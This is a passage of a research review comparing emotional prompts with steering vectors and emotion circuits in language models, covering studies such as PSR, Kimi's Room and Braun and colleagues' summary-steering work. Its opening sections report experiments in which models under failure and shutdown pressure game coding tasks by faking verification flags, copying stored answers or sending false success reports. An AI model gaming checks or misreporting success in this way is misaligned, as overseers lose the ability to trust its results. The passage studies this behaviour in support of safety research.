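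The relation between predicting cheating and controlling it varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the vector cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% on a different programming task, but the vector's reading didn't distinguish runs that cheated from runs that failed honestly. In Gemma-4-31B, steering on the contradictory tests could lower cheating from 42% to 20% or raise it to 56%. On a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work, steering with task badness or desperation had no effect. The instructions didn't make clear whether copying was forbidden, so the model may not have treated it as cheating.

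This study comes closest to connecting text and vectors through one quantity, as the shared-variable hypothesis requires. Reports of failure raise the reading, and changing the reading directly changes how often the model cheats. However, the vector that reduced cheating to 39% was about ten times as large as the natural rise before a cheat, so the natural rise probably explains only part of the behaviour. The researchers didn't test calming text, but they suggest changing how an agent learns of its failures. A further experiment could check whether gentler reports lower both the reading and the rate of cheating.

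### An authorization vector with similar effects

The other forum post concerns Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model that had no special training to cheat. The prompt tells the model that it has failed a coding benchmark seven times and faces shutdown if the eighth attempt fails. It also mentions a way to fake success. The experimenter steered the model with a combined vector for calm and confidence, mostly with 50 runs per condition. Another language model judged whether each reply involved cheating.

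| Way to cheat | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a variable that marks the solution as verified | 4% | 26% | 44% |
| Copy an answer from a stored file | 0% | 46% | 8% |
| Send a false report of success to a server | – | 56% | 43% |

As calm and confidence increased, the model cheated more on the variable and less on the stored file. A vector for calm alone changed cheating on the variable by at most 7 points, so confidence may matter more there. With the stored file, steering in either direction reduced cheating, which could also happen if steering just disrupted the model's plans. These results don't support the claim that calm models generally behave better.

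The experimenter then made a vector that was not intended to represent an emotion, using 100 pairs of stories about AI agents that acted with or without authorization. They removed any overlap with the calm vector and tested the result with 100 runs at each setting. In the condition with the largest effect, the model cheated in 20% of runs with the vector subtracted, 65% without steering and 72% with the vector added. Subtracting the vector accounted for 45 of the 52 points between the lowest and highest rates. Steering clearly changed the cheating rate in seven of the nine conditions. The exceptions were writing a false result into a database and one version of the stored-file task, in which the model cheated in only 4% of runs without steering.

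An emotion vector's effect on behavior therefore doesn't by itself show that emotion is the cause. A vector for permission can have effects just as large, and a vector for calm and confidence might work partly by making the model write like an agent that has permission. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues more generally that a model needs emotion concepts to predict human text, so steering them can change what it writes even if the emotion belongs to a character or the user.

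The authorization vector also shifts affect. Adding it moved the hidden states of the replies by 7.2 units along its own axis, 3.4 along the calm axis and 2.8 along the confidence axis. This may be because an agent with permission writes more calmly. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) suggests another possible cause: models store many features in overlapping directions, so adding one disturbs others.

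Authorization steering may have changed tone but not conduct on the database task. It reduced the share of hedging replies from 76% to 1%, while cheating stayed at about 8%. However, the two judge models' labels for hedging hardly matched, and their labels for cheating also differed. For one set of unsteered replies, one judge labeled 80% as cheating and the other 33%. These disagreements make the exact rates less credible than the large changes.

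This study also found directions that predict cheating without controlling it. Subtracting one of them in three conditions changed cheating by −10, +3 and +7 points according to one judge, and by 0, −30 and +2 according to the other. A prediction can mislead because a probe may learn to recognise the conditions in which cheating is common. Separate probes on the prompt had mostly learned this. They reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 in familiar conditions but about 0.50, no better than chance, when the experimenter left a whole condition out of the training data. All the prompts included the shutdown threat, so the study has no calming text to compare with the calm vector.

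### Calm and pressuring instructions

Usman's *Under Pressure* (2026) tests both emotional prompts and steering vectors on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. The four coding tasks are impossible under their stated rules. One requires summing a list of any length in constant time. After the first attempt, a follow-up message either calmly asks for the most truthful answer or says that a narrow shortcut is acceptable if the visible tests pass.

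Usman computed a vector by subtracting the average hidden state of the calm replies from that of the pressured ones. Usman then tested steering on four other prompts, each forcing a choice between an honest option and a shortcut.

| Measure | 0.8B model | 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest wording after calm text | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Honest wording after pressuring text | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Shortcut wording after calm text | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
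| Shortcut wording after pressuring text | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Probability of shortcut, no steering | 15.8% | 51.8% |
| Probability of shortcut, steered toward calm | 27.2% | 44.8% |
| Probability of shortcut, steered toward pressure | 11.8% | 58.7% |

In the 2B model, text and steering have effects in the same direction. In the 0.8B model, the steering effect reverses, and the calm vector makes the shortcut more likely. With only four prompts, neither result is reliable. The text results also come from the coding tasks and the steering results from the forced choices, so calming text and a calm vector weren't tested on the same scenario.

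The text results are also less clear than they look. Usman scores replies by searching for certain phrases, and the pressuring message contains two of the shortcut phrases, "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests". The calm message contains "cannot" and "general case", which count as honest. A model that repeats its instructions can therefore score as honest or dishonest without any change in its code. A better sign of cheating is a program that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one. Neither model wrote such a program in this comparison, even though the wording of their replies changed a great deal.

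A larger experiment on the 0.8B model, with eight follow-up messages and 20 runs for each, suggests that permission matters more than distress. The pressuring message led to shortcut wording in 11 runs and to three programs that passed only the visible tests. Shaming the model, or telling it that senior leadership was watching, never led to shortcut wording, and a message about an urgent outage led to it in three runs. Yet the outage message moved the hidden states furthest from the calm condition, while the pressuring message moved them least.

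The other stressful messages may still have affected behavior in ways not captured by this scoring. After messages about shame, approval, threat or urgency, 7 to 9 of the 20 programs passed every hidden test, compared with one after the calm message. Since the tasks are impossible within the rules, these programs presumably broke a rule. But the calm message also told the model that the constraint couldn't be met, and that information, rather than emotion, could explain the difference.

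The steering test can't settle this, because Usman added the vector at the model's final layer. Almost no computation follows that layer, so the vector can shift the scores of the two answers but can't change how the model weighs them.

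## Copying a prompt's effect with a vector, and using the two together

Most experiments so far compare a prompt with a vector that researchers built separately, usually by averaging over emotional examples. If their effects differ, text and vectors may work differently, or the vector may just be a poor match for the prompt. Training the vector to change the model's hidden states as the prompt does helps distinguish these explanations. Experimenters can also apply a prompt and a vector together and check whether the combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

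### Training steering to imitate a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte, whose measurements of a sycophancy prompt showed large shifts on some tokens and almost none on others, built a steering method around that unevenness. They call it Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. PSR keeps a single direction z, but uses each token's own hidden state to work out how far to move along it:

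h′ = h + β λ(h) z, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Here β is the overall steering strength, and training sets z, w and b. The function λ should be zero on tokens that the prompt would not affect and large on tokens that it would change a lot. A simple function of a token's state may be able to predict this, because in attention, how much a token takes from a prompt depends partly on the token's own state.

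Training starts from a reply that the model wrote under the prompt. The researchers run this reply through the model with the prompt in the context, and again without the prompt but with PSR switched on. They then adjust z, w and b to make the two sets of hidden states as similar as possible. Leaving out averaging constants, they minimise

loss = Σ_k Σ_i ‖h′_ki − p_ki‖² + max(0, 1 − Σ_i λ(h_i))

where h′_ki is the state of token i at layer k under PSR and p_ki is the state of the same token under the prompt. The first part covers the steered layer and every later one. The last term stops λ from settling at zero everywhere. An alternative objective ignores the hidden states and only makes the prompted reply more probable.

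The main test used three personas: evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up. None of these is an emotion, and Heyman and Vandeputte used apathy, the trait closest to one, only to tune the method. For each persona, the model answered 20 training questions under five instructions, ten times each. Heyman and Vandeputte discarded replies that were incoherent or didn't show the trait, then tested the result on 20 new questions. A language model scored how strongly each reply showed the trait. Since stronger steering makes text less coherent, the table compares the methods at the strength where their text was as coherent as the prompted text.

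| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained on the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained on the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

PSR at all layers scores higher than the prompt on every model, though by only a point on the two Llama models. It had two advantages over the prompt, since it learned only from replies in which the prompt had worked and the researchers could adjust its strength. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that PSR reproduces the prompt exactly.

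The results were similar on a broader test of 500 concepts. On a scale from 0 to 2, PSR at all layers of Gemma-2-9B scored 1.12, compared with 1.08 for prompting and 1.05 for constant vectors. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, PSR had a larger lead over prompting, 0.87 to 0.73, but its answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

### What the gain implies about a constant vector

The persona scores roughly show what limits a constant vector. At a single layer, training the vector on the prompt instead of taking a difference of averages adds 14 to 29 points, and letting the strength vary by token adds another 9 to 25 points. The largest gain, 35 to 41 points, comes from steering with constant vectors at all layers instead of one. Once every layer has its own trained vector, varying the strength by token changes the score by only −3 to +5 points.

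A constant strength is therefore a handicap mainly when the vector acts at one layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that with constant steering at all layers, the model itself redistributes the push to the appropriate tokens. They base this on a measure of how far steering misses the prompt's displacement:

error = ‖d_prompt − d_steering‖ / ‖d_prompt‖

Without steering, the error is 1. In the earlier toy example, where steering moved the state by (3, 0) and the prompt moved it by (3, 4), the error is 4/5. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, steering at one layer gives an error above 1 at that layer, so the steered states are further from the prompted states than the unsteered ones are. In later layers, the error falls below 1.

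From layer 10 onward, PSR at all layers comes closer to the effect of a prompt than a second prompt with the same meaning does. Averaging explains some of this, because Heyman and Vandeputte trained PSR on five instructions at once, so it should land near the middle of their effects. If the five effects scatter independently around a common centre, two of them are typically about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the centre. Even so, the result suggests that a vector's effect can fall within the range produced by ordinary differences in wording, at least for this trait.

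This makes the emotion experiments harder to interpret. In Tak and colleagues' gambles, for example, the fear vector came from a probe and was applied at two layers, which is closer to the weaker methods in the table than to the stronger ones. That choice of vector could explain part of the gap between prompted and injected fear. The same may apply to *EmoRSS*, which tried to reverse the effect of an anxious remark by subtracting an average shift at one layer and position.

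PSR would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could train it on the instruction to be afraid, then repeat the gambles without that instruction. If the model still refused nearly every gamble, the refusals wouldn't depend on having the instruction in the context. The thinking traces would also be informative, since the model would have no request to act afraid that it could mention.

A single direction can't reproduce every prompt. On instructions about format, such as asking for an answer in two sections, training barely reduced the difference in hidden states for several types. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of these instructions with a prompt and 71.9% with the best version of PSR. Some of these instructions include a number, which a vector trained for sections in general can't specify. A vignette about a particular dismissal may be more like these instructions than like a persona. Heyman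 and Vandeputte say that their method replaces single instructions and not yet full system prompts.

### Emotion circuits

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (October 2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues also derive an intervention from a prompt's effect, in this case for emotions. Their method changes selected neurons and attention heads instead of the whole hidden state. A neuron is one entry in the calculation that a layer performs on each token, and an attention head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel.

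Wang and colleagues used a language model to write 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. The 480 texts contain no explicit emotion words. Llama-3.2-3B replied to each text six times, each time with an instruction for a different emotion, such as "Always reply in anger". For each text, the team subtracted the average hidden state across the six runs from each run's hidden state, which removes the content that the runs share. They used the remainders to obtain a direction v for each emotion at each layer.

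They then looked for the neurons that push the hidden state along v. The contribution of neuron j is

c_j = g_j (u_j · v)

where g_j is how active the neuron is and u_j is the vector that it adds to the hidden state when active. For attention heads, they switched off one head at a time and measured how far the state's position along v dropped. Only a few components in each layer had much influence. Switching off the top two to four neurons per layer caused a sharp drop, and switching off many more added little.

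An emotion circuit is a set of such components chosen from across the network. It includes an average of ten per attention or neuron stage, or about 560 in total for Llama, with more from stages that have more influence on the final state. To induce an emotion without the instruction, the team added to each selected component the average difference the instruction had made there.

GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the style of each reply matched the emotion, on 480 new texts. The table gives averages over the six emotions.

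| Model | Prompt | Emotion vectors | Emotion circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.96% | 91.22% | 99.65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7% | 32.5% | 66.2% |

Wang and colleagues claim that circuits beat both prompting and steering, which is true for Llama but not for Qwen. Even on Llama, circuits beat prompting by only about 20 replies out of 2,880. Their lead over vectors is larger but depends heavily on surprise, which the vectors induced only 67.7% of the time. Excluding surprise, the vectors average 95.9%.

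On Qwen, circuits work much better than vectors but much worse than the prompt. Circuits produce disgust in every reply but anger in only 18%. The vectors fail on anger, sadness, fear and disgust, and Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. The circuits' perfect score on disgust doesn't fit that explanation well, unless they somehow avoid the resistance for disgust only.

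The judge also had an easier task than PsySET's judge. It was given the target emotion and only had to decide whether the text's style matched, so a reply that mixed anger and disgust could count as a success for either. The near-perfect scores on Llama are therefore not comparable with PsySET's tone scores.

High accuracy on expression is also weak evidence that a circuit affects decisions. The method selects components that push the state toward the direction for expressed emotion, so it has no basis for including one that makes the model avoid risks without making it sound frightened. The test replies were at most two sentences long and involved no choices. Tone diverged from self-report in PsySET, and from decisions in Tak and colleagues' tests without a thinking trace. A model with a fear circuit could likewise sound afraid in every reply and still gamble normally. Running the gambles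 with the circuit, and again with the instruction it came from, would test this directly.

Wang and colleagues take outbursts such as "Whoa?!" as a hint that the model generates the emotion internally rather than complying with a cue. The outbursts are weak evidence, because the values added to the circuit come from runs in which the model was instructed to reply in that emotion. The circuit may therefore carry part of the instruction, as PsySET's most successful vectors for self-report seemed to.

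### Whether equal movement means an equal state

Some comparisons treat a prompt and a vector as equally strong if they move the hidden states equally far along an emotion direction. Two results from 2026 weaken that assumption. The first is that how clearly emotion can be read along the direction depends on the instruction, and the second is that what a shift means can depend on its size.

In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (EACL 2026), Maheswaran and Desarkar trained probes to tell which of six emotions a text expresses, using the last token's hidden state at each layer. The probes concern emotion that the model reads in a text, not emotion that an experimenter induces in the model. The model saw the text alone, with an instruction to identify the emotion, or with that instruction and some examples.

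Instructing the model to identify the emotion changed where in the network the emotion was readable. For Twitter messages in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy without the instruction peaked at 57% in the early layers and fell to 54% by the end of the network. With the instruction, accuracy rose from 57% at layer 3 to 81% at layer 25. With a longer version of the instruction, accuracy at layer 25 was only 54%. The emotion may be clearer in the last token's state when the model is about to name it.

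Some of the results support a common emotion direction. Vectors from different collections of text were similar in the later layers, and a vector from one collection could classify the emotions in another with little loss. However, a role instruction and a steering vector leave different text in the context, so the same probe at the same layer may detect the emotion more clearly in one condition than in the other, which could bias a comparison. Using the same final question in both conditions and taking readings at several layers would reduce this risk.

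The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that greater distance along it means more of the concept. Hewitt (2026) questions this scale in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In a note from November 2026, Hewitt describes a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths, without inducing the other three. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated third one.

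This is possible because later layers don't just pass an added vector along. Many of their calculations have thresholds. Suppose that m is the steering strength and that a later layer computes

r = max(0, m − 1) − 2 max(0, m − 2) + max(0, m − 3)

The result is zero up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and is zero again from 3 upward. A behaviour that depends on r would appear only at strengths between 1 and 3. A network contains thousands of such thresholds, so a training procedure has many ways to find a vector whose effect changes with strength.

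Hewitt found these vectors by adjusting their values until the model behaved as intended. Most emotion vectors come from averages of hidden states, which involve no such search, so they may behave more simply. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that an average isn't obviously more natural, and that anyone who thinks it is should define "natural". The note doesn't rule out that some directions do work in proportion to their strength.

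The evidence for emotion vectors is mixed. The effects of sadness in PsySET and of injected fear in the gambles grew gradually with strength. But when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues doubled the strength of their task badness vector, the model misread test results instead of showing a larger version of the same effect. Hewitt's result is an existence proof, so it doesn't show that emotion vectors usually behave this way, but it does mean that researchers have to measure the effect at each strength they compare.

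### Using a prompt and a vector together

If a prompt and a vector raise the same internal quantity, their effects should add up until that quantity reaches its limit. Suppose a fear prompt alone raises the log-odds of a cautious choice by 2 and a fear vector alone raises them by 1.5. Together, the prompt and vector should raise the log-odds by 3.5. But if the shared quantity can raise the log-odds by at most 2.5, the joint effect will stop there, even on a task where the model could still become more cautious.

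A joint effect of 3.5 could also come from two unrelated influences. A joint effect of only 2.5 would be more informative, provided that some other treatment could push the choice further. The closest published evidence is about the sentiment of summaries, not emotional decisions.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested thirteen models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They used mean-difference vectors to control the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries, with 100 pairs of contrasting texts for each property. They also prompted for the same properties, for instance by telling the model to emphasise optimistic viewpoints. The table shows the average sentiment of news summaries by Llama 1B, where negative numbers mean negative sentiment.

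| Treatment | Toward negative | Toward positive |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Vector, strength 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Vector, strength 2 | −0.55 | 0.79 |

With a neutral prompt and no vector, the score was −0.08. The vector therefore had about the same effect as the prompt at strength 1 and a larger effect at strength 2. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective.

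Combining a prompt with a vector gave the strongest control of every property. With Gemma 12B, a prompt plus a vector at strength 0.5 moved sentiment to about 0.5 when steering positive and −0.5 when steering negative. The vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. Braun and colleagues describe this as a synergistic advantage, but the two effects could also simply be adding together. If the vector's effect is roughly proportional to its strength, it contributes about 0.17 at strength 0.5, and the prompt would have to contribute the other 0.33. That is realistic, since the encouraging prompt alone raised sentiment by 0.35 on Llama 1B.

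The advantage of combining the prompt with the vector shrank at higher strengths. This could be the saturation that the shared-variable hypothesis predicts, but sentiment scores also have a maximum, which any two effective treatments would eventually reach. A better test would use a measure without that limit, such as how large a payoff must be before the model takes a risk.

The toxicity results look more like a true interaction, but they could also come from the prompt and the vector adding in log-odds. At moderate steering strengths, Llama 3B's summaries became much more toxic only when the prompt also encouraged toxicity. Suppose toxic text starts at log-odds of −5, a probability of 0.7%, and the prompt and the vector each add 3. Either one alone raises the probability to 12%, and both together raise it to 73%. This looks like synergy on a graph of percentages, even though each still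 adds 3 to the log-odds.

Combining the two can also lower the quality of the summaries. Prompts alone had a negligible effect on quality. As steering gets stronger, the summaries first include made-up facts that fit the requested tone, such as good news that isn't in the article, and at still higher strengths they repeat words associated with the property. In larger models, these problems appeared only at higher strengths. Braun and colleagues found that the combination gave the best overall balance between control and quality, but only at moderate strengths. In one Qwen model, when the two were used together to control topic at strengths above 1, the summaries matched the reference summaries less closely than with steering alone.

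Invented facts can also confound experiments on decisions. If a fear vector makes a model invent a danger in its thinking trace, the model's cautious choice may be a reasonable response to that danger. The experimenter would then have changed what the model takes to be true rather than how it weighs a given risk.

Braun and colleagues tried to preserve quality by switching off the vector on tokens whose states already lay further along its direction than the average positive example. This helped but weakened control. If the vector were combined with a prompt, the same rule would switch it off wherever the prompt had already moved the states past that average.

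A vector trained to copy an instruction can also strengthen that instruction's effect. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of format instructions, adding single-layer PSR to the prompt raised accuracy on all four models, including from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3-mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B. Coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100.

Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen include something close to a joint test for emotions, although they didn't design it as one. Their texts work a little like short vignettes, describing good, neutral or bad events without naming an emotion. With the sadness circuit active, replies sounded sad after 32% of good events, 43% of neutral ones and 96% of bad ones. With the happiness circuit active, replies sounded happy after every good event but only 60% of bad ones. The text and the circuit seem to reinforce or oppose each other, but showing whether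 their effects simply add up would require the rates for the same events with no circuit active.

### Kimi's Room

A prompt and a vector can also oppose each other. In *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)*, a forum post from November 2026, Kalfus combines a text that denies emotion with a vector that induces it, using two open models, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.6.

The model first reads a 975-word argument that language models can't feel emotion, and agrees with it. Kalfus recorded one such reply from each model and used it in every test. The conversation then moves to an unrelated question, such as how porcelain is made, and an answer fixed in advance. While the model processes this answer, Kalfus adds an emotion vector, a control vector or no vector. Kalfus removes any vector before asking whether the model felt anything.

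The porcelain answer is fixed, so no steered text enters the context and the words are the same in every condition. Only the hidden states for that answer differ, and later tokens can still attend to what the model stored from them. Any systematic difference in the final reply must therefore come from those stored states.

Kalfus also included controls for the argument, including one that leaves it out of the model's context. For Qwen, Kalfus also fine-tuned a version on 1,200 answers that the model had written with the argument in its context, but left the argument out of the training text. Kalfus trained another version the same way, using an argument that the model can't count letters. Comparing these two versions separates the effect of denying emotion from the effect of fine-tuning in general. It also avoids a difference in length, since the test has about a thousand more words in the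 context with the argument than without it.

Kalfus calls the results preliminary in the title. He claims only that they perhaps show some internal effect of emotional introspection, and states that they are not evidence for or against consciousness. The results come from two models, with a single recorded reply from each, so they can't establish how general such an effect is.

The comparison with the control vector matters most, because a model may detect that something was injected without being able to identify it. Mahowald (2026) replicated earlier injection experiments in large open models and found that the models could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A model that reports feeling something after a sadness vector may therefore only be reporting that its states were unusual.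 It would be better evidence if the model named sadness more often after a sadness vector than after a control vector. Even then, the stored states might just be making sad words more likely in the reply, consistent with the shifted-word hypothesis.

A plain "no" is also hard to interpret. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report that a model simply asked about an injection almost always answers "no", although the injection makes "yes" slightly more probable. An argument against machine emotion probably makes "yes" less likely, so the model could still answer "no" even if the vector has an effect. Comparing the log-odds of "yes" with and without the vector would reveal that effect. If the vector raised them by the same amount whether or not the argument was present, the effects of the text and the vector would be additive. A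 smaller rise after the argument would mean that the text had changed how the model used the injected state.
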